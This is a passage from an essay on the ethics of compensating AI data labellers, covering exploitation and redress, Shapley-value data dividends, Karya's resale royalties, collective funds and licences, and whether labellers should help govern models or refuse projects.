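The philosopher Hillel Steiner argues that whether a labeller's low wage is exploitative depends on why her alternative is only $10. He considers the wage exploitative if an earlier injustice took away her better options. If she earns little only because her skills aren't in demand, he thinks it is not exploitative, however badly she needs more.

The argument for redress is that an injustice worsened the labeller's alternatives, the developer pays her less as a result, and people who profit from an injustice should give up the gain even if they didn't cause it. If she earns $15 an hour but could have earned $18 elsewhere in a fairer world, the developer would have had to pay her at least $18, so the injustice saves it at least $3 an hour.

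Zwolinski objects that people often profit from injustice without doing anything wrong. If an arsonist burns down a house, a builder can charge the owner the normal price to rebuild it. The builder gets a customer because of the crime but doesn't charge more because of it, whereas an AI developer may pay workers less because of injustice. The developer could answer that it, too, pays the normal local rate. The strength of that answer depends on whether the injustice has already lowered the local rate.

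It would be very hard to estimate how much of a Nairobi labeller's low pay comes from colonial rule, trade rules or bad government, and how much has innocent causes. Dauda and Dierickx describe corrective justice as restoring the balance between a wrongdoer and a victim, in proportion to the wrong. A developer founded in 2015 is seldom the wrongdoer. The labeller's unemployed neighbour may have suffered from the same injustice without getting the job.

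A tax would avoid some of these problems. The bioethicist Angela Ballantyne, as Dauda and Dierickx report, proposed a global tax on the extra profit companies make by moving medical research to poor countries. An AI developer that pays $1.50 an hour in Kenya for work that costs $15 in the United States saves $13.50 an hour, so a 10 per cent tax on the saving would raise $1.35 an hour, nearly as much as the worker's wage. The money could go to labellers' neighbours as well as to the labellers.

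Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Discipline and Label* that data annotation looks like a voluntary exchange but is a relationship of domination and exploitation, because people with few other ways to meet their basic needs depend on companies that set the terms. They don't say what fair terms would be. If the problem is the companies' power, a royalty wouldn't solve it, because a vendor could pay one and still suspend workers without explanation.

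Redress can take forms other than payment. In *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) studied Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets to counter online abuse. Safety tools often work badly in Indian languages, which leaves people exposed to abuse that the tools would catch in English. Tattle asked 23 social workers, journalists, psychologists and others who knew this abuse well to write 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing language models. The participants worked together in six 90-minute workshops and chose one of the two types of harm to cover.

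One of the researchers helped to run the project, so the assessment isn't independent. The project still shows how data work can help repair a wrong, because many contributors belonged to or worked with the communities left unprotected by the missing safeguards. Tattle also wanted to pay them as experts, above a living wage, but found it hard to decide what a "just reward" would be. Most labelling has no such connection to a past wrong. For example, when a worker in Nairobi ranks career advice for Americans, the work doesn't help repair the history that makes that worker cheap to hire.

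### Whether alignment work is a special case

The comparison with factory workers would be less convincing if alignment work differed from other jobs in some important way. One possible difference is that labels shape a model's values, and so affect how it talks to hundreds of millions of people about medicine, politics or suicide. But teachers and newspaper editors also shape what people believe, and we pay them salaries. If a few thousand labellers influence everyone else, other people have a reason to want some control over the model, but this influence hardly justifies giving the labellers more of the profits.

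Red-teaming and labelling violent text carry psychological risks that most office work doesn't, though policing and nursing carry them too. These risks justify higher pay, limits on exposure, and treatment for as long as the harm lasts. The cost of treatment depends on how ill the worker is, so a red-teamer with nightmares should get the same care whether the model made a billion dollars or never went on sale.

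Labellers may be training their own replacements, which is the most distinctive feature of their situation. Ajunwa calls workers' data "captured capital" when employers use pressure to collect it and then use it to automate the work. On this account, companies pay workers for their services but never for their data, even though workers may eventually lose their jobs because of it.

This describes the tailors outside Delhi better than it describes labellers. The tailors were paid to sew, and the factory took the video as an extra, whereas labels are the product that a labeller sells. But she may still be selling them too cheaply if she doesn't know what they are for. Suppose her job would have lasted five years, but her labels help train a model that can replace her after three. If the job pays $5 an hour more than her alternative and she works 1,500 hours a year, losing it two years early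 costs her $15,000. She could have asked for more at the start if she had known.

A worker who asked for a share on their own might not have gotten one, because the developer could have hired someone who didn't ask. Experienced workers also trained their successors long before AI, usually without a share of what those successors produced. But an apprentice replaces one person and then earns a wage, while a model can replace thousands, and the income from it goes only to its owner.

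Many of those thousands never labelled any data. A translator who loses work to a chatbot has lost as much as a labeller who trained it, so paying only labellers would miss most of the people affected. Ajunwa proposes three remedies that could be combined: elected councils with a say over workers' data, collective licences like the actors' agreement, and a tax on companies that automate, which would fund a guaranteed income for displaced workers. The guaranteed income fits the problem of replacement best, because it would go to people who lost their jobs whether or not they supplied data.

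### Back pay and continuing payments

An unfairly low wage creates a debt of a fixed size, and so does unpaid waiting time. If the competitive rate was $22 an hour and a labeller worked 400 hours at $15, the developer owes her $2,800, plus interest if it pays late. Once she has been paid, the debt is settled, even if the model later earns billions.

A worker's claim continues after she has been paid only if something else continues or changes. For example, the vendor might license her transcripts for a purpose she never agreed to. It would then need her permission again, and she could name a price. She might still be ill because of the work, or her contract might have promised her a payment for each use.

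Uncertainty is a good reason to write such a promise into the contract. When a doctor writes a medical grading rule, neither side may know whether the developer will use it a hundred times or a million, so a flat fee of $500 could be far too much or far too little. If the developer instead paid her $200 upfront and one cent per use, she would reach $500 after 30,000 uses and $10,200 after a million. She would also carry some of the risk, because after a hundred uses she would have only $201.

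A developer's growing profits do not by themselves entitle labellers to a further share. The profits may come from a faster data centre or a better sales team, while the old labels contribute no more than before. If the developer knew when it hired a labeller that her work was worth far more than she thought, and hid this from her, she has grounds to reopen the deal. But a generalist who ranked everyday answers for a competitive wage has a weak claim to anything more from that developer if it told her honestly in the contract how it would use her work. Few of the labellers in the surveys seem to have had such a contract.

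## How a share could be calculated and paid

A developer that owed its labellers a further share, or chose to pay one, would have to decide how large the share should be and how to divide it. It could try to measure how much each person's labels improved the model, or follow a simpler rule, such as paying a fixed percentage of revenue. The results of measurement depend on choices that reasonable people would make differently, so it may be less fair than it sounds.

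### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The simplest measure is leave-one-out value, which is how much less a model would be worth without one person's labels:

leave-one-out value of person i = v(N) − v(N without i)

N is the whole group of labellers, and v(N) is the value of a model that learned from all their labels.

Suppose labellers A and B supply the same information, worth 60 whether it comes from one or both. C supplies different information worth 20, so all their labels together are worth 80. If A's labels were removed, B's would still provide the same information, so A's leave-one-out value is 0. B's is 0 for the same reason, and C's is 20. The three values add up to only 20, which leaves the other 60 credited to nobody.

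Developers often want alignment labellers to agree, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The more similar their labels are, the less the model's performance drops when one person's labels are removed. If shares are based on that drop, as in the leave-one-out method, a well-trained team could be paid almost nothing.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this problem. It imagines the labellers joining one at a time, credits each of them with what they add on arrival, and averages the results over every possible order:

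| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 20 |

With more people, a formula is easier than a list:

Shapley value of i = the sum, over every group S that excludes i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

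In the formula, n is the number of labellers and |S| is the number of people in S. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller positive whole number, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the people in S arrive before i. A adds 60 when A arrives first, which happens in a third of the orders, and when only C arrives before A, which happens in a sixth. In the other half, B is already there and A adds nothing. A's value is therefore 20 + 10 = 30.

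Shapley values always sum to the total, so they are a natural way to divide a fixed pot, but they are open to cheating. If A opened a second account and submitted the same labels through it, the three accounts would split the 60 equally, giving A 40 and B 20.

### How small choices change a data dividend

Data dividends are payments or services that people receive because their data helped to train a profitable system. Unlike a wage, a dividend can compensate people for data that the system has already learned from. The idea became prominent in 2019, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said consumers should be able to "share in the wealth that is created from their data".

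In *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, Vincent and Hecht (2023) tested what would happen if a government or company based dividends on the measured value of people's data. They generated artificial data, trained a simple classification model on batches of 200 data points, and treated each point as one person's contribution. They measured each point's value with a version of the Shapley value that lets the designer choose whether to give more weight to what a point adds to a small dataset or to a large one.

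The highest value of any data point was 7.34 percentage points of accuracy when the weight was on small datasets, and 0.7 when it was on large ones. The data and the model were the same, and both settings are defensible. Labellers who joined at the start of a project could argue for the small-dataset setting, since the developer had little data then.

The effects of other choices depended on this one. Sorting the data into 16 categories instead of two cut the highest value from 7.34 to 2.90 when small datasets counted most, but widened the range of values when large datasets counted most.

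The designer must also turn the values into money. Some values are negative, because some data makes a model worse, and few people would accept a dividend scheme that sent them a bill. Vincent and Hecht tried three solutions. If three labellers had values of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, the solutions would divide $100 like this:

| Rule | Value 0.1 | Value 0.2 | Value −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise all values until the lowest is zero | $40 | $60 | $0 |
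| Treat negative values as zero | $33 | $67 | $0 |
| Pay everyone with a positive value equally | $50 | $50 | $0 |

Under the first rule, a labeller's pay can rise just because somebody else's labels are even worse. If a fourth labeller joined with a value of −0.2, the person with −0.1 would go from nothing to $12.50.

The value of a person's labels also depends on the test used to measure improvement. If a developer tests a model on questions about American law, a New York lawyer's labels gain value and a Breton speaker's lose nearly all of theirs. Vincent and Hecht suggest that designers could use this effect deliberately by testing how well a model works for people whom technology has served badly.

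Calculating the values exactly also takes a lot of computation. Leave-one-out values for n contributions require n rounds of retraining, and Shapley values require 2ⁿ. For InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors, that means about 40 rounds for leave-one-out values and about 1.1 trillion for Shapley values. Researchers use approximations instead, but these involve further choices and add some random variation, so a worker's payment might change for no reason that anyone could explain to them.

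Vincent and Hecht recommend measuring the value of groups instead. If the contributors formed ten groups, exact leave-one-out values would take ten rounds of retraining, and exact Shapley values would take 1,024. Payments also tended to be more equal with a few large groups. Each group would still have to divide its payment, but its members could choose the rule and would know who had done the difficult work.

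These experiments used a much simpler model than a chatbot, so we can't use their numbers to work out what any labeller should receive. Results for a chatbot would probably also be sensitive to design choices, because a chatbot does many more things that a designer could choose to test.

### Prices based on a dataset's usefulness

Developers could also use measures of value to set prices before they buy the data. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models*, model a market in which buyers and sellers can all see how much a dataset would improve each developer's model. A developer won't pay more than the improvement is worth to it or more than its remaining budget. The seller's best price always equals the maximum that one of the buyers would pay.

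Suppose one developer would pay up to $100 for a set of medical labels and another up to $60. The seller does best by charging $60 and selling to both, which brings in $120. If the second developer would pay only $40, the seller should charge $100 and sell only to the first.

In this model, a developer that pays less than the seller's best price gains at first but loses in the long run, because underpaid sellers leave and take their data with them. This assumes that sellers react strongly to low pay, but Dube and colleagues found that employers on Mechanical Turk lose very little work when they cut pay. A developer that hires generalists with few other options might be able to underpay them for years. The model fits specialists better because they can leave more easily.

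Many labellers don't even know who the client is, so the assumption that everyone knows what the data is worth is also unrealistic. But developers already run tests to decide which data to buy. If vendors shared even rough results with workers, the workers could use them to bargain.

In Wharton Human-AI Research's *AI Horizons*, Beibei Li, a co-author of the paper, suggests that governments could start by adopting fair data pricing in public projects such as healthcare, and companies could start by testing royalty-style pay for labellers.

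### Why AI feedback and reuse make tracing harder

Suppose a labeller in Nairobi ranks 500 pairs of answers. The developer uses her rankings to train a reward model and, as in the Skywork project, to guide another model that labels new pairs. To calculate her leave-one-out value, the developer would have to repeat all the later training and labelling without her 500 pairs. Training involves randomness, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. The effect of removing her labels would probably be smaller than that difference, so the developer couldn't distinguish it from random variation.

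Approximate methods can trace some of a model's behaviour back to its training data without retraining. Vincent and Hecht discuss research at Anthropic that did this for large language models. A few passages had an unusually large influence, but the behaviours the researchers examined came from "the collective contributions of many training examples". This suggests that individual contributions are hard to separate partly because of how models learn, and not only because computing power is limited. That is a reason to pay groups.

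Because labels are reused, somebody would also have to decide when a labeller's claim ends. Companies that have no contract with her may train on her labels, and a developer may train its next model partly on the outputs of the last one, so her labels could still slightly affect products released years later.

A contract can avoid much of this by linking payment to an event that a company already records, such as the sale of a dataset, so that nobody needs to know how the labels affected a model.

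### Karya's resale royalties

Karya, a nonprofit that launched in Bengaluru in 2021, is the best-known organisation to have tried this. It started by paying people in rural India to record speech in languages that AI systems handle badly, such as Kannada. Its work now includes alignment data. According to its website, its workers and experts judge Claude's answers in seven Indian languages for Anthropic.

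When TIME visited in 2023, Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. It also promised workers all the revenue from any resale of their data, divided according to the hours each had worked. Karya's co-founder Manu Chopra gives an example in Samarthya-Howard's interview *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (2025). If Google pays $100 for a dataset, about $75 goes to the workers and $25 covers Karya's costs. If Microsoft later buys the same dataset for $100, the workers get all of it because Karya has already recovered its costs.

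When TIME visited, Karya had paid $116,000 in royalties to around 4,000 workers, an average of $29 each, and nearly $800,000 in wages to some 30,000 people. The reporter spent two days with workers in two villages and met nobody who had received a royalty. Chopra said this was because those workers had only just started.

Karya has grown a great deal since then, and by July 2026 it reported $4.42 million in wages and more than 200,000 people enrolled on its platform. That is about $22 per person, although some of them may have done little or no work, and one worker it profiles has earned $2,762. If royalties had grown as fast as wages, they would now total about $640,000, but Karya's July 2026 figures don't include royalties, and neither do its *2024 End of the Year Report* (2024) and *End of The Year 2025* (2025). Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*, an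 opinion article by two economists at an Indian university, describes the royalty payments as "thin".

One reason may be that some of Karya's largest datasets are free. Nearly 48,000 people contributed to Project Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects now open to everyone. Contributors may benefit if the free data leads to better technology in their languages. But companies don't need to buy a dataset they can download for free, so those contributors can't expect resale royalties.

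Companies may also want data that their competitors can't have. Chopra says that an exclusive dataset costs a buyer about ten times as much, because it can't be sold again. If Karya divided an exclusive sale of $1,000 in the usual way, the workers would get $750 immediately. With the $100 dataset they would get $75, and they would need seven resales to pass $750. So a high initial price can be better for workers than a royalty.

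Exclusivity is a bigger obstacle to resale royalties for preference labels than for speech recordings. Chopra says that most Indian-language datasets are not exclusive, because many companies can use the same recordings of a language such as Kannada. But a developer that pays people to rank the answers of an unreleased model will seldom want a competitor to buy the results. The labels might be valuable for years without being resold, in which case the people who ranked the answers would receive no royalty.

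Karya's descriptions of its royalty promise also differ. According to its impact website, workers own their data and earn royalties "whenever it is used", while Chopra says they own it "in principle" and are paid when a dataset is sold again. The difference in pay could be large, because a company that buys a dataset once can train ten models on it.

Karya has shown that a vendor can pay royalties when several buyers want the same data. The evidence for its wages is much stronger than for its royalties. Based on what workers said they had earned before, Karya estimates that its work raised their annual incomes by an average of 25.8 per cent in the 2025–26 financial year. Most had previously had no income of their own.

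### A certain wage or a possible royalty

Karya pays its royalty on top of a high wage. A vendor could instead replace part of the wage with a royalty, which would make the worker bear some of the risk.

Suppose a worker can choose between $15 an hour and a deal that pays $12 an hour now, with a 10 per cent chance of another $20 later for each hour worked. The second deal pays $14 an hour on average, because 10 per cent of $20 is $2. That is $1 less than the certain wage, and nine times out of ten the worker gets only $12.

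The two offers would have the same average value only if the chance of a royalty were 15 per cent. Even then, many workers couldn't afford the risk. The vendor also knows far more than the worker about which datasets resell, so it could offer royalties mainly on the ones it doesn't expect to sell again.

Pooling royalties reduces the risk. If the vendor combined the royalties from 100 datasets and divided them among workers by hours worked, each worker would receive close to the average. But the vendor could have paid that average as a higher wage from the start. A royalty is safest for workers when it is added to a wage that is already fair.

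### Shares and cooperatives

Shares in a company give workers part of its future profits without anyone having to trace their labels. If the vendor Mercor, valued at $10 billion, had set aside 3 per cent of its shares for the 30,000 experts who work through it each week, each would have held shares worth $10,000 on paper.

They couldn't have spent that money until someone bought the shares, which might have taken years, and the price could have fallen in the meantime. Companies usually give employees shares to persuade them to stay, but a labelling project may last only a week. A vendor that required two years of continuous work before workers owned their shares would exclude nearly everyone. Equity would suit a small group of specialists who help a developer for a long time better than it would suit generalists who move between platforms.

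In a cooperative, the workers own the business, elect its board and share any surplus. Stocksy, a Canadian photo agency, belongs to its photographers in this way. A labelling cooperative might charge developers $40 an hour, pay its members $28 and spend $8 on software and finding clients. This would leave a surplus of $4 an hour, so a member who worked 500 hours in a year would receive an extra $2,000. The members could also decide how much monitoring to allow and which clients to refuse.

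According to TIME, Karya is an American nonprofit that controls two Indian organisations, one of which must donate its profits to the other. In 2023, grants paid the salaries of all its full-time staff. This structure removes the founders' incentive to cut wages, but it doesn't give the workers votes. Karya isn't organised as a cooperative, although BMZ Digital.Global's *Can data work be fair for all, Mr. Seshadri?*, an interview on a German government website, calls it a "data cooperative".

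A cooperative would need money to build a platform before it had any clients, and would then have to compete with vendors that pay their workers less. It would also share out only what developers pay for labels. Its members would gain from a highly profitable model only if they could charge more for the next job.

### A collective fund

A collective fund, which developers would pay into by a formula, could give workers part of the developers' own income.

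At the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1 per cent of revenue, a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay $20 million. If 100,000 people had labelled data for it, each would get $200. Vincent and Hecht mention a tax of 1 per cent of revenue on companies that depend on data, which would raise each person's share to $2,000.

A payment of $200 would be worth about 13 hours' work to an American who earned $15 an hour, and most of a month's pay to a Kenyan who earned $250 a month. For someone who had labelled data for 400 hours, it would equal a pay rise of 50 cents an hour. A developer that wanted to help generalists could raise their wages by that much instead, and they would get the money sooner.

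Equal payments would also not reflect how much each person had worked. Suppose half of the 100,000 had worked 20 hours each and the other half 380. Together they would have worked 20 million hours, so a fund that paid by the hour would pay $1 for each. The occasional workers would get $20 each and the regular ones $380. Vendors already record hours in order to pay wages, so paying by the hour would need no new measurements. It would leave out time spent waiting for tasks, unless the vendors recorded that too.

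A fund can also buy services that are hard to provide through individual payments, such as counselling. If a course of counselling cost $1,000, $20 million would pay for 20,000 courses. That could be a better use of the money than paying each person $200, because the harm is concentrated among people who read graphic material, and it may continue after the vendor that hired them has closed.

Vincent and Hecht cite a warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that some cash-for-data schemes could push poor people to share more of their data than is good for them. The risk is greater if a fund rewards people for handing over new personal data than if it pays for work they have already done.

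A fund for labellers would also need a law or a binding contract behind it, or it would probably stay as empty as the Cali Fund.

### Windfall pledges and sharing between countries

Some proposals would share the gains from AI with everyone, whether or not they supplied data. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. They wanted companies to agree early, while such profits were unlikely and the promise therefore cost little.

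Under one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 per cent of world economic output. It gives away 1 per cent of profits between that level and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent of profits in the next band. If world output were $120 trillion, the first threshold would be $120 billion. A company with a profit of $220 billion would owe $1 billion, or about 12 cents for each person on Earth. One with a profit of $2.2 trillion would owe about $211 billion, or roughly $26 each.

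Under a windfall clause, the hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue would owe nothing, even if all of it were profit, so the clause would not help a labeller who needs counselling this year. The clause is also based on distributive fairness, so she would have the same claim as someone with no connection to data labelling. It would help a translator who had lost work to a chatbot much more than a labellers' fund would.

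In international policy, "AI benefit sharing" usually refers to sharing between countries. A government or company might give poorer countries computing power, cheap access to its models or a portion of its income. Cheap access would let a Kenyan hospital use a model, while computing power could help Kenyan engineers build their own, if they also had the necessary staff and electricity.

Kenya could ask for this money or equipment because it is poor, or because Kenyans helped to train the models. The second reason is based on fair exchange, but the help would go to the state. A labeller would benefit only as much as other citizens, unless the agreement reserved part of the help for data workers.

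### Licensing schemes for authors

Authors, who usually received nothing when AI companies trained on their work, have made more political progress than labellers. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025) sets out one of the most ambitious proposals, drawn up by a committee led by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade. The committee rejected a copyright exception that would let companies train commercial models for free, because it would leave creators "powerless to seek compensation".

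It proposed a compulsory licence instead. AI companies could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and the owners couldn't refuse. According to a European Commission summary (2025), companies would owe royalties only once they commercialised a model, and would pay a fixed share of their worldwide revenue into a central pool. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) adds that a new central body would collect the money and that owners would have to register their works to receive any.

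The plan avoids both tracing and thousands of separate negotiations. Its weakness is in getting money from the pool to the authors. Takshashila Institution's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026) objects that a government body is badly placed to choose the right royalty rate, and that the paperwork may put off genuine creators. It also warns that the money may never reach them, citing an Indian labour welfare fund that had collected 5,200 crore rupees (52 billion, or roughly $600 million) without paying it out. A fund for labellers could also leave money unpaid.

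Collective licences can work when someone keeps good records. The MLC, which runs a blanket licence for songwriters and music publishers in the United States, had processed more than $4 billion in royalties by March 2026. A streaming service can count how often people play each song, but a chatbot keeps no similar record of which books or labels contributed to an answer. India's new body would therefore have to divide its pool by some other rule.

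The Indian plan has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). In July the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the news agency ANI while ANI's lawsuit continues. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that the judge provisionally found that training on them did not infringe copyright, and thought that requiring licences from many sources would make developing a language model uneconomic.

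A single compulsory licence would address the judge's concern about many sources. But if the provisional finding stands, AI companies will have little reason to pay for one unless parliament requires it.

Even if India adopted the plan, it would do little for labellers. Copyright almost certainly doesn't cover their rankings. They have usually signed away the rights to their demonstrations, so any royalty on those would go to the developer.

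## Whether supplying data gives a right to help govern the model

A royalty would give a labeller more money but no influence over the chatbot she helped to train. Suppose she ranks its answers to questions about abortion. She might want a say in her working conditions, such as whether she can skip questions that upset her. She might want a say in the labelling instructions, which could require her to prefer neutral answers, or in how the released model behaves, including whether it takes a side on abortion.

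Data workers mostly ask for better conditions. The African workers whom Pidoux and colleagues studied objected to how their employers treated them, not to the nature of the work. Most of the organising efforts described in *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) also put pay and job security first, although many organisers thought these demands were inseparable from ethical responsibility for the technology. A say over the model's behaviour is harder to justify than better pay or conditions, because it would give labellers power over people outside their workplace.

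### Coyne's three roles for annotators

Coyne argues that how much weight a developer should give a label depends on the annotator's role. Some annotators extend the designers' judgment by trying to answer as the designers would if they had time to read every output. The designers can therefore overrule any label they think is wrong.

Other annotators provide evidence about something the designers may not know, such as whether a drug dose is correct or whether a community finds a word offensive. The designers would be irrational to ignore good evidence, but they can weigh it against other evidence.

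When annotators have the authority to settle a question, the designers have a reason to follow the decision, even one they think is mistaken, much as a losing candidate has a reason to accept an election result.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who predict the designers' choices well | Which answer best fits company policy? | As error, which the designers can correct |
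| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | As a sign that someone is mistaken |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | As part of the finding |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | As a dispute to settle by a fair procedure |

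Suppose 100 annotators judge a joke, and 30 find it offensive. If their job is to extend the designers' judgment, one side has misread the designers, and the designers can say which side. If the developer wants to know what the public thinks, the minority's view is part of the answer, and recording only the majority's verdict would lose it. If the group has authority over whether the model may tell the joke, a majority vote could decide, though the group might first want a rule to protect the people the joke is about.

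Coyne thinks who has a say in a chatbot's behaviour should depend on the question. The developer can decide the tone of voice itself, because the chatbot is its product, but it should ask people with medical knowledge about drug doses. For political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, Coyne favours binding input from the public.

Giving annotators more than one role on the same question can be misleading. A developer that removes annotators for disagreeing with it can't also claim that the rest represent the public. Coyne warns that such a developer might seem to have handed over responsibility for the model while keeping control of it. OpenAI avoided this with InstructGPT by stating that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences. But its instructions told labellers to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful,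 and harmless" without making clear whose standards to apply.

### Why a lone annotator has no authority

Philosophers have proposed several ways for one person to gain authority over another, including consent, fairness and democratic representation. Coyne argues that none of them gives a lone annotator authority just because she does the job. A chatbot's users never agreed to follow the annotator's views on abortion, for example, and nobody elected her to represent them.

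Coyne thinks only a random or representative group could have authority, and probably only with the developer's consent. Coyne compares this to a government that creates an independent agency, decides its purpose, and then does not interfere.

If a developer can dissolve the panel after an unwelcome decision, the panel is only advisory. To give the panel a real share in governing, the developer's consent would have to be hard to withdraw, for example because it was part of a binding contract or the company's charter. A legislature could also impose a panel on an unwilling developer, but the panel's authority would then come from the law rather than from the developer's consent.

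Coyne also gives reasons to leave some decisions with developers. They have a stake in their product and reputation, and someone must be accountable when a model causes harm. If a panel approved a kind of answer that led to a death, the developer might blame the panel, which could have disbanded months earlier. One solution would be to keep the developer liable because it chose to release the model.

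### Workplace democracy

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1985 that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it is also justified in governing a company. Managers, like governments, make rules that other people must obey. Critics often reply that employees can resign more easily than citizens can emigrate, but this is less convincing for a labeller with no other source of income.

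Dahl's argument supports giving labellers a say over the rules they work under, including the labelling instructions and the rules on monitoring and suspensions. Labellers also know a lot about these rules. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project described by the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, 17 data workers from countries including Kenya, Syria and Brazil studied their own working lives as co-researchers.

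The argument is harder to apply to the model's behaviour, because labellers don't have to obey a chatbot's answers. One could reply that workers who ran a company would also decide what it sold. But most labellers work for a vendor. If they ran it, they could turn away clients but wouldn't control the developer that trains the model.

Giving annotators even a say over their instructions would change normal practice. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) observes that small groups of researchers and developers usually write the instructions, which annotators tend to accept as correct. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers and concluded that workers in insecure jobs often give the labels they think the client wants, because honest disagreement could cost them money. It recommends that workers help write the guidelines and be able to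 refuse tasks without damaging their ratings.

How much control workers should have over the instructions depends on their role. If they are applying the designers' judgment to more cases, the designers can reasonably make the final decisions, though it would still help them to hear which instructions are confusing. If the developer wants the workers' own knowledge or opinions, instructions that push them towards a particular answer defeat the purpose.

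### Being affected by the model and knowing its failures

People might also be entitled to a say in a decision because it affects them. A chatbot's answers about abortion affect labellers, but they also affect its users and some people who never use it. If a model affected 50,000 labellers and 500 million users equally, the labellers would be entitled on this basis to about 0.01 per cent of the votes.

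Labellers have a better claim to special knowledge. A red-teamer who has spent months trying to break a chatbot may understand its failures better than its designers do. People's backgrounds also affect what they notice. Munir and colleagues cite research in which annotators were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and other research in which men missed street safety risks that women perceived.

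This knowledge is a reason for developers to listen to labellers, but not to obey them. A surgeon knows more than the patient about an operation, yet the patient decides whether to have it. Labellers' knowledge also has limits. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), annotators reflected on how their social position shaped their judgments, and some pointed out what they could not know about discrimination they had never experienced.

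Sharing personal knowledge can also be distressing. Participants in *Activating the Annotator* (2026) labelled potentially hateful posts after answering questions about their own lives, and several disclosed discrimination or insecure immigration status. The researchers treat this emotional work as a burden on the annotators. A developer that wants such knowledge should pay for it and let people keep their experiences private.

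### Responsibility and the right to refuse

Krystal Kauffman began working on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2015. In *Done Data Work?* (2026), Kauffman recalls that a client called GeoHIVE offered enjoyable tasks, such as marking tortoises in aerial images of the Galápagos Islands. One day the task was to mark border crossings instead, and the examples showed footpaths and tyre tracks in a desert. Kauffman completed a few tasks, suspected that the labels would help someone catch migrants, and stopped. GeoHIVE turned out to belong to Maxar, a satellite company with US defence and homeland security contracts, but Kauffman never learned what the labels were for.

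A data worker interviewed for *The Future of Tech Labor* felt powerless on realising that their labels might have helped train weapons, and said, "Nobody asked me if it was okay."

People have a strong interest in not contributing to something they believe is seriously wrong. This interest supports a right to know a project's general purpose and to refuse to take part. It doesn't support a right to control what the client builds, because Kauffman could avoid contributing further by stopping work, even if someone else took over.

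People are mainly responsible for what they can control, so a labeller who can't influence how a developer uses her labels deserves little blame for it. Her lack of control reduces her responsibility for the model but doesn't entitle her to more power, so shared responsibility is not a reason to give labellers shared control.

Kauffman suggests that platforms could add a box that lets workers exclude themselves from weapons and surveillance projects. Platforms already ask workers which devices they own and hide tasks that don't suit them. Existing protections tend to concern upsetting material. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), OpenAI said that annotators of sensitive content could opt out at any point, but that doesn't help someone who objects to a purpose they don't know about. An opt-out box would have the same weakness unless clients described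 their projects honestly. *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’* (2025), a Global Voices article about Syrian data workers, calls for more openness about what such work is for.

A right to refuse could also distort the data. Suppose a developer asks 100 people to judge a set of posts, and 50 of them would call the posts offensive. If 30 of those 50 refuse because the posts upset them, only 20 of the remaining 70 people will call the posts offensive, and the rate falls from 50 per cent to 29 per cent. The developer could reduce this distortion by recording refusals and looking for replacements with similar views or backgrounds, but it shouldn't force people to stay.

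### When data workers stopped a project

DataWorks, a small data firm inside an American university, shows what workers can achieve by saying no when their employer lets them. *When Workers Want to Say No* (DiSalvo, Rothschild and colleagues, 2024) describes how the firm hires people from communities with little access to technology careers and pays them a salary with health insurance. For about three and a half months, its workers attended weekly workshops on machine learning and the harm data can do.

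A few months later, a researcher at another institution hired DataWorks for a project on African American Vernacular English. The workers, all Black, had to mark whether short statements were examples of the dialect. Some statements came from social media and others from an algorithm that the client already knew was flawed.

Many of the statements were sexual, homophobic or racist, and the workers asked for a remedy. They also doubted that there was a single Black vernacular, since they knew only a Southern one. Then they began to question the project's purpose. One asked, "Who really wants to be able to identify Black speakers?" They worried that someone could use the technology against their community, so the work stopped until the client answered their concerns, and DataWorks kept paying the workers in the meantime.

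The client promised to filter out profanity. It also let workers mark a statement as "concerning" and added a space for comments. The workers finished the first batch, but the second still contained offensive material. This time the lead researcher met them and agreed to stricter filtering. She also offered to sign an agreement, written by the workers, on how the data could and could not be used. The workers completed the project after she signed.

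The workers had gained influence over their working conditions, the labelling form and the later use of the data. But they didn't claim to speak for everyone the technology might affect. When the lead researcher suggested that they also write translations, they declined because they "could not represent all Black people". This supports Coyne's view that doing the work doesn't make someone a representative.

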